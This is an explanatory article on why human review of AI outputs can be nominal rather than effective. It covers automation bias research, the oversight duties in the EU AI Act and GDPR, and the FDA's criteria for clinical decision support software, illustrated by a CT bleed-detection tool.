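# Human oversight of AI outputs: why review can exist on paper and fail in practice, and how to test it

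## What human oversight of AI outputs is meant to do

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system's operation and outputs and to intervene to reduce harm. Legislators and hospitals rely on it where a wrong output could injure people or violate their rights, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In daily work, it is often a single step in which a reviewer must accept, change or reject an output, such as a suggested diagnosis or a draft letter, before it takes effect.

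In emergency radiology, for example, a patient may arrive after a fall and have a CT scan of the head, a series of cross-sectional X-ray images. An AI tool analyses the images, highlights a region that may contain fresh blood and attaches a probability. A radiologist then accepts or rejects the flag. Such a tool is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of this case to illustrate its framework for oversight, and lists the risks as missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

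### Approval and oversight

Suppose two radiologists work with this tool. One compares the highlighted region with the rest of the scan and accepts the flag because she agrees with it. The other accepts every flag without opening the images. As long as the tool is right, the hospital's log contains the same entry for both. Their entries differ only when the tool is wrong, for example when it marks a harmless calcification as blood and only the first radiologist rejects the flag.

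Human oversight of an AI output means that somebody could have stopped the output if it was wrong, and would have done so. A click on "approve" does not establish this. Oversight is nominal when a review step exists in the procedure but does little to stop wrong outputs. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed arrangements can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing on data protection, similarly distinguishes "meaningful" involvement, which improves the decisions, from a "symbolic gesture".

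Approving outputs is only one way a person can oversee an AI system. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists others: monitoring a process with the option to intervene, correcting results, pressing a stop button, and re-examining an output after someone contests it.

Gaube and colleagues propose a working definition of oversight that excludes some arrangements treated as oversight in practice. Under this definition, oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to designate people for it and train them. A nurse who happens to notice an odd flag is helping, but an organisation cannot rely on that happening. Oversight includes both monitoring and intervening, and its effectiveness depends on whether harms become less likely and less severe, which a count of completed reviews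 cannot establish. The definition allows the same person to use a tool and oversee it, as a radiologist might when reading a scan.

### Three meanings of "effective"

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before.

The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the patient moved during the scan and the tool returns no result, the radiologist reads the blurred images herself. She needs to know enough about the situation to take over safely, but she does not have to notice that something went wrong.

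Error detection is harder because a wrong output looks like any other. The tool marks the calcification with high confidence, or marks nothing on a scan that shows a thin layer of blood. The radiologist has to notice the problem and decide whether to override the tool. Her success depends on whether the error is detectable in the material she has, whether she has the skill to find it, and whether the available intervention works.

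In its most demanding sense, oversight is meant to achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where the person and the system together perform better than either would alone. This requires the reviewer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones in place. A reviewer who corrects most of the errors can still lower overall accuracy by overturning correct results. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The radiologist corrects 30 of those errors but also overturns 40 of the 950 correct results. That leaves 20 uncorrected errors and 40 new ones, for a total of 60 wrong results, ten more than the tool would have produced without her.

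But a raw count treats all errors alike, and some do more harm than others. If the 30 errors she corrected were missed bleeds and her 40 mistakes led only to a second scan, the hospital might well prefer the 60 errors to the 50.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the research on synergy between people and systems as mixed. Critics find little evidence that organisations can reliably combine human and machine abilities into better decisions than either would make alone, while other studies show operators catching automated errors. Error detection seems the sensible minimum for a review step meant as a safeguard, because handover offers no protection against an error that looks like a normal result, and a review can prevent serious harm without achieving synergy.

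### Four conditions for a working review

The three meanings describe what a reviewer should achieve. Sterz and colleagues ask what she needs to achieve it. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the CT case, if the reviewer lacks any one of these, the review step remains in place but is ineffective.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose the tool's flag immediately alerts the neurosurgical team, and the radiologist's rejection changes a database entry but does not recall the alert. The patient is then on the way to the operating theatre even though the radiologist has examined the scan and reached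 the right conclusion. A real option does not become a pseudo-option because it is unattractive, so a radiologist who can recall the alert by making an awkward telephone call still has causal power.

A reviewer has epistemic access when she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. She does not need perfect knowledge. But if her screen shows only the words "haemorrhage suspected" and a probability, without the images or the highlighted region, she can press "reject" but has no way of knowing when she should. The same problem can arise when she sees the images but does not know that the tool often fails on patients who have had brain surgery.

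Self-control, in this account, means that a person can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Monotony or severe lack of sleep can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind cannot help wandering. A radiologist near the end of a night shift, after sixty correct flags in a row, may look at the sixty-first without taking it in, even though her screen shows everything she needs and the reject button works.

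Fitting intentions concern what the reviewer wants. She may doubt a flag but let it through because her department rewards fast reports, or because she must justify every rejection in writing. The task itself can also reduce her motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Four workshops cannot show how common this reaction is, but they suggest that a badly designed review task can discourage people who began it in good faith.

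Separating the conditions helps because each failure needs its own remedy. Training reviewers, for example, will not fix a reject button that has no effect or give them access to images they cannot see. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the key terms, "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, vague because the required level depends on the setting. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to settle how much is enough. A hospital can therefore use the conditions to find out why a review step fails, but it still needs evidence about outcomes to learn whether the step works.

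According to Sterz and colleagues, three of these conditions also make a person morally responsible for a risk: causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. A responsible person who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. They caution against reading this as a definition of legal responsibility. A hospital therefore cannot make a radiologist morally responsible for the tool's errors just by writing her name into the procedure. If she lacks the images or the power to recall an alert, the hospital has someone to blame but no safeguard. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

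In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether a meaningful choice would have led anyone to prevent the crash.

### Automation bias and its origins

A reviewer may begin with all four conditions in place and lose some by working with the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, as when she accepts the flag on the calcification. In an error of omission, she misses something the tool did not flag, such as the thin bleed on a scan it passed as clear. The term comes from aviation research. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied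 professional pilots in simulated flights and attributed both errors to using automated cues instead of actively searching for information.

Bainbridge (1983) described an earlier form of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*. In industrial plants, automatic controls ran the process and a human operator watched for faults. Engineers had installed the controls because the controls did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that the controls were doing it properly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. A computer may weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She also cited research which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Having the operator keep a log does not solve this,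 because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The comparison with radiology has limits. A radiologist reading one scan after another is busier than an operator in a quiet control room, and she can look at the same images as the tool. Checking a risk score that software computes from hundreds of values in a patient's record is closer to Bainbridge's impossible task.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, measured both kinds of error. Eighty students took part in simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it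 missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. On average, they thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors.

Even so, the aid improved their overall performance, to 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. But the students did little better than someone who always followed the aid, who would have got 88 events right. Skitka's averages imply that they responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed and incorrectly to 4.97 of the 88 on which it was right, a net gain of less than one event in a hundred. An organisation that looked only at total performance would have seen the improvement but missed how little the students added as a check on the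 aid.

The simulator experiments used students, so only experiments with clinicians can establish how large the effect is in medicine. But expertise alone does not seem to remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Their conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent it may be slightly too strong, because in an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training that focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. For the hospital, this would mean that warning radiologists about false flags may help, but bleeds the tool fails to mark would remain a problem even with a second reader.

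Whether the radiologist stops a wrong result therefore depends on a series of conditions, starting before she opens the scan. A law or hospital policy has to give her a duty that goes beyond signing off. She needs to know what the tool received and what it produced, and she has to form a judgement, which the tool's suggestion and the way the screen presents it can distort. If she doubts the result, she needs the power to act on that doubt. Someone also has to measure how often she catches the tool's errors, because a log of accepted flags looks the same whether or not she read the images.

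## How European law words the duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the main oversight duty, which applies to high-risk AI systems. These include most AI medical devices, as well as systems for areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 binds the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, which uses it. In the CT example, the provider is the company that sells the bleed-detection tool and the deployer is the hospital. Neither article will apply before December 2027, so for now their wording is the best guide to what they require.

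### Article 14 clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments to the AI Act. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which makes the reviewer a final safeguard.

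Paragraph 2 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. If the tool's instructions require radiologists to compare every flag with the images, a radiologist who accepts flags without doing so is arguably misusing the tool. Decades of research on automation bias make it hard for a provider to claim that this behaviour was unforeseeable.

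Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the assigned people to do. Some of its verbs describe the product, while others describe a person's state of mind or a result, which affects how much an inspector could observe.

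| Wording | What it describes | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|
| "effectively overseen" (paragraph 1) | A property of the product, defined by a result | The interface and its controls; the result only through a test or data on outcomes |
| "enabled" (paragraph 4) | A property of the product as delivered | Screens, controls, instructions and training material |
| "properly understand" and "duly monitor" (4a) | A state of the person and an activity | Whether the instructions list known weaknesses, and whether reviewers can name them |
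| "remain aware" of automation bias (4b) | A state of the person that has to last | Warnings and training records, but not the awareness itself |
| "correctly interpret" (4c) | A result in the person's judgement | Reviewers' readings of sample outputs whose meaning is known |
| "disregard, override or reverse" (4d) | A power that depends on the product and the workplace | Whether the control works, and what happens elsewhere after someone uses it |
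| "intervene" or "interrupt" (4e) | A property of the product | Whether the system halts in a safe state when someone stops it |

The verb "enabled" applies to all of paragraph 4. The provider has to deliver the tool in a way that allows a radiologist to understand it and interpret its flags correctly, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not have to make sure that she does. A provider could therefore argue that a clear manual is enough, even if nobody at the hospital opens it.

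Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, reject a similar argument about awareness. They argue that the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 sets the standard for the legal assessment, and that the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures had worked. Their reading seems better, because paragraph 1 would otherwise add little to the list in paragraph 4. Under it, an inspector could ask the provider for evidence that radiologists using the tool catch its errors. But Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors radiologists must catch or how to measure it.

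An inspector can check whether radiologists interpret the tool's output correctly without judging their diagnoses. Suppose the tool attaches "90%" to a flag. The number might be the chance that this patient has a bleed, or an internal score that does not correspond to any such chance. The provider knows which it is, so the inspector can ask radiologists what the number means and compare their answers with the documentation.

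The three verbs in clause 4(d), "disregard", "override" and "reverse", apply at different moments. A radiologist disregards a flag by reading the scan as if the flag were not there, and overrides it by recording a different finding. If the tool has already alerted the neurosurgical team, neither helps, and she needs to reverse the alert. To test whether she can, an inspector would have to look beyond the radiology software and check that a recall reaches the surgeons. The stop button in clause 4(e) is easier to test, but it halts the whole system, which is a crude response to one wrong flag from a tool that is usually right.

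Clauses 4(d) and 4(e) correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and clauses 4(a) and 4(c) to epistemic access. Their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, have no clear counterpart in the list. The clause on automation bias comes closest, but a radiologist can be aware of automation bias and still be too tired to look properly. The list also does not cover a department that rewards fast reports.

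### What the hospital has to add

Deployers must fill some of these gaps. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

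An inspector could check much of this from documents. The hospital can produce the names of its reviewers, their qualifications and training records, and a written rule that lets them reject a flag without a superior's consent. "Support" is harder to define. It could reasonably include enough time to open the images, but Article 26 does not limit how many scans a radiologist may review in an hour.

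Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The provider might specify that a radiologist must compare each flag with the scan, while the hospital decides how many scans she reads and how late she works. If she then accepts a wrong flag, the provider can point to its instructions and the hospital to her training certificate. The review has failed even though each may have done what its own article most plainly requires.

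### Awareness of automation bias

Clause 4(b) names automation bias, the only cognitive bias mentioned in the AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on people's excessive trust in machines and called for safety by design and appropriate training to overcome it. The recitals of the final Act, which explain its provisions, no longer contain that passage.

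Their main criticism is that awareness is a narrow remedy for a problem with many causes. The research they draw on links automation bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the hospital controls most of the rest, yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Some measures may also reduce automation bias without raising awareness of it, such as a hospital giving its radiologists fewer scans per shift.

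Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat clause 4(b) as a duty to notify, and only tell reviewers that automation bias exists. Skitka's flight simulator experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough, since her students followed the aid even after being warned that it could be wrong. The experiment did not test the clause directly, because the warning was about the aid's errors rather than the students' own tendency to follow it. But even the training on automation bias that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried was only a partial remedy.

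The Act's wording could support a broader duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but it is not settled law.

Enforcement would be difficult even then, because awareness is an internal state. A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could serve as evidence that a provider or deployer had failed to enable that awareness. One wrong decision would rarely be enough to show bias. A radiologist who accepts a false flag may have relied too much on the tool, or may have studied the images carefully and still made a mistake. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions under controlled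 conditions, and re-creating a hospital's review process for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier instead expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review. An expert might find, for example, that a radiologist accepted sixty flags in a row after only a few seconds on each.

Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision was. In radiology, a later scan or an operation may reveal whether there was a bleed. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring, where no comparable check exists. A provider states that its system selects candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold. But EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics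 than on context, so a reviewer who lets the list stand may be deferring to the system or making a defensible judgement.

Pressure against automation bias can also go too far. To show compliance, a provider could design its system to present its outputs as doubtful, which would encourage reviewers to reject more of them, including correct ones. This would harm the deployer and the patients or applicants affected. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people make the decisions. That choice would make little sense for a hospital, since a patient whose bleed goes untreated is just as badly off if a radiologist wrongly rejected a correct flag as if the system missed the bleed.

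Laux and Ruschemeier propose adding a "state-of-research" clause to the harmonised standards, the technical specifications meant to help companies comply with the Act. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The most rigorous version would require them to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would accept the cost of this for all high-risk systems, and suggest a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists as an alternative.

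The proposal addresses the right problem, because it would bring workload and design into a duty that now mentions only awareness. How much it would achieve depends on whether the standards only refer to research or require a test. A company could satisfy a reference to research by citing a few papers, whereas a test would give an inspector results to examine. The research is unsettled on causes and remedies, as the proposal acknowledges, and industry may gain too much influence over the standards. The proposal relies on standards partly because an amendment to the Act seemed unlikely to happen soon. Parliament and the Council amended the Act a year later but left the clause on automation bias unchanged.

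### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) is the most concrete oversight rule in the Act. It covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

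This rule is easier to inspect than "remain aware" because it specifies how many people must check, what they must do, and what may not happen until they have done it. An inspector could look for two names and two confirmations, both recorded before the action. The inspector could also test whether the two people checked "separately" by seeing whether the software shows the second person the first person's answer. The records cannot show whether either person compared the faces. A second crew member helped little in the simulator research, so the number of reviewers is weak evidence that the check works.

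The rule also has a wide exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exception applies only where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, but Article 14(5) does not define what would make it disproportionate.

People whom the police identify after the event, for example from recorded footage, still have some protection. Under Article 26(10), law enforcement authorities may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the output of the identification system. Involving one person might satisfy that rule, depending on how much that person must do for the decision not to rest solely on the output.

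### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has consented to it.

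Article 14 of the AI Act applies to certain kinds of system, however large a part people play in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if people play no real part. An organisation can therefore try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, which gives it a reason to create the kind of nominal review that the AI Act is meant to prevent.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate the two ideas by comparing people to gates and switches. A gate is a person whose contribution the process needs, and a switch is a person who can change the course of a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the CT tool's flag takes effect only after a radiologist signs it off, she is a gate, however routine her signature. If the tool alerts the surgeons by itself and she can recall the alert, she is a switch. Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a gate.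 Oversight under Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to correct the system, and a person who signs everything is a gate but not much of a safeguard. The same radiologist can be both a gate and a switch, and Baum and Laux argue that designers have to plan for this.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, even though a bank employee could make the final decision on the loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores banks use when they decide on loans but does not grant or refuse the loans itself. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a score counts as an automated decision if it was decisive for the final decision, even if the person responsible had both the formal and the substantive power to decide otherwise.

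Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority, and they might still follow the credit score almost every time. EU data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. After SCHUFA, that looks too optimistic unless the oversight changes how decisions are made. Laux and Ruschemeier also consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

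Dutch courts have addressed this question in cases about ride-hailing drivers. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court treated Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as solely automated decisions because no person took part in them. The harder case concerned Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to show that its reviewers had done real work, which is a considerable advantage for drivers who cannot see how the decisions are reviewed.

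The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the distinction into law by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In earlier guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said that reviewers should take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A radiologist, for example, would need the images and the patient's history as well as the flag, and would need to be free to reject the flag.

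### Application dates and medical devices

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing says legislators postponed them because the necessary standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready.

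The CT tool would normally fall under the later date. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, and Taylor Wessing notes that the vast majority need this assessment, including software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support. During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, but the final compromise left them in. As the law stands, their providers will have to comply with both Article 14 and device law.

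That could change in two ways before August 2028. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit certain duties for products whose own safety laws give equivalent or better protection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new provision, which covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission could therefore limit Article 14 for some devices, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. It could not use this power to limit the hospital's duties in Article 26. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the measures.

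The planned revision of the EU's device rules could go further. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. Only a short list of the Act's provisions applies to Section B products, and it includes neither Article 14 nor Article 26. Unless device law replaced these duties, the hospital would no longer have to assign competent reviewers, and the provider would no longer have to make review possible.

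Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the revision on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, members want to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, and want the Commission to propose rules designed for AI devices. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could fill part of the gap. The full Parliament was due to vote on the committee's text in its session of 14 to 17 December, before negotiations with the Council. AI medical devices are still directly under Article 14, but that may change before the article applies to them.

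It is unclear whether the duty applies to some clinical software. An ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, is high-risk under the product rules only if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes considerable variation in whether scribes are classed as medical devices. Some assessments have concluded that a scribe may not be a device if it only writes a first draft for the doctor to review and confirm, although opinion seems to be moving towards treating scribes as devices.

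If the narrower view prevails, the doctor's review helps take the scribe outside the rules that would require that review to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier identify a similar problem in Article 6(3), which exempts some systems in the Annex III areas from the high-risk rules. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and one ground for exemption depends on "proper human review", for which the Act sets no standard. They propose letting providers claim the exemption only after checking their systems against Article 14's safeguards on automation bias.

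## How United States rules on clinical software word it

In the United States, whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, including much of the software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software is excluded if it meets four criteria, and the fourth is that clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. A developer that makes review possible may therefore avoid the device rules altogether, whereas the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make review possible in addition to their other duties.

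### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the criteria and explains how the agency interprets them. It is non-binding guidance, and "should" in it marks a recommendation. The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one the FDA issued on 6 January.

The first criterion excludes software that acquires, processes or analyses medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor. The CT tool that looks for bleeds fails this criterion, so it is a device even if radiologists check its flags carefully.

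Under the second criterion, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, which can come from the patient's record or from sources such as clinical guidelines. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device.

The third criterion requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, so software that advises patients does not qualify. The FDA also excludes software that issues a specific diagnosis or directive, or that is meant to replace the clinician's judgement. For example, a ranked list of treatments meets the criterion, but a sepsis alarm does not.

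The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that "it is not the intent" that she "rely primarily" on them in deciding about an individual patient.

This wording is about the software's purpose, so a developer can satisfy it without showing that clinicians actually review the recommendations. It also does not require hospitals to make clinicians review them. The software does not become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation unread.

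The classification matters because a developer can sell a non-device product without the FDA's clearance or approval. However, Congress allowed the health secretary to return a type of software to device regulation if that software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and allow time for comments.

### What the developer should disclose

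To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals the software is for and which patients it covers;
- the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general method, the data, and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the findings apply to her own patients;
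- information about the individual patient that bears on the recommendation, including anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input value.

The first three items can go in a manual, but the last has to appear in the software's output. The FDA wants the most important information first, with further detail available, so that clinicians are not overloaded. It makes no exception for complex or proprietary software, and it does not treat AI separately. It mentions "AI/ML techniques" only in a list of methods that a developer might summarise, alongside expert panels and statistical modelling. Developers may use a different approach if it also enables review.

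Two of the FDA's examples show how much can depend on disclosure. Both programs use a patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, then rank approved drugs. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks depression treatments. The cancer program meets the fourth criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The depression program does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device.

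The difference between them does not depend on which ranking is more accurate. The FDA asks developers to describe their validation results but sets no minimum level of performance, so a developer who candidly reports mediocre results could still satisfy the fourth criterion. The FDA also does not ask whether doctors open the study reports. In both examples, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies, and the developer does not have to check that expectation against a clinic's schedule.

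A long description may not be enough. In another example, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The labelling explains the software's purpose, users and outputs. The FDA still classes it as a device, because the clinician cannot tell what information the software took from the patient's record or which variables influenced the recommendation. The clinician also lacks details about the development and validation data, such as the patients' breast density and ethnicity.

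Under the guidance, developers "may need" to do usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether they meet the criterion. The guidance contains no stronger request for evidence about real users.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The January 2026 guidance replaced a version from September 2022. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, one addition is enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for certain products. The FDA still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific output instead of options. But enforcement discretion now covers such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

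These products are still devices. The FDA has only stated how it plans to treat them, and it could change that plan without an act of Congress. It also gives examples of "clinically appropriate" rather than a definition. In one, diagnostic software may name a single condition when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The developer has to make that judgement first, and if it is wrong, the clinician sees one wrong answer and no alternative that might prompt doubt. The fourth criterion therefore matters more for these products than for software that offers a list.

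The FDA also changed where it discusses time-critical decisions. The 2022 guidance placed them under the third criterion, as one sign that software directs a clinician instead of advising her, according to a summary in The National Law Review. The FDA now discusses them under the fourth criterion, together with automation bias. Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The 29 January version deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions, but many of the examples still cite both criteria.

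Urgency fits better under the fourth criterion because it makes a recommendation harder to check, whether or not the software presents the recommendation as an order. The FDA states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, but it considers only the urgency of the clinical task. A doctor may have weeks to decide on a treatment but only a minute to look at the software's recommendation, because forty other results are waiting.

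Commentators disagree about how far the revision goes. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said it was intended to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an industry blog post, describes a significant relaxation, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The revision does relax the rules for software that gives a single recommendation, but for all other software the central question is still whether a clinician could review the basis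 for the advice.

### Cardiovascular risk in the future and in the next 24 hours

Two examples in the guidance show where urgency changes how the FDA treats a program. The first program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. The FDA lists this program among those that qualify for enforcement discretion.

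Suppose a doctor sees a patient's high score at a routine appointment. She can check the inputs and notice that his blood pressure was taken on a day when he was in severe pain. She can measure it again, consider his family history, which the program does not use, and discuss treatment at the next visit.

The second program does the same job but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA regulates it as a device. The inputs are no harder to understand, and the developer could supply an identical manual. But the doctor has to decide whether to send the patient to hospital today, and the FDA does not expect her to have time for an independent review.

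The FDA sets no cut-off between time-critical predictions and longer-term ones. It would use enforcement discretion for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it would regulate software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate. The FDA considers the heart failure prediction time-critical but doesn't say how far ahead it looks. A developer whose product predicts risk over the next two weeks would have to base its case on the clinical decision that follows the prediction.

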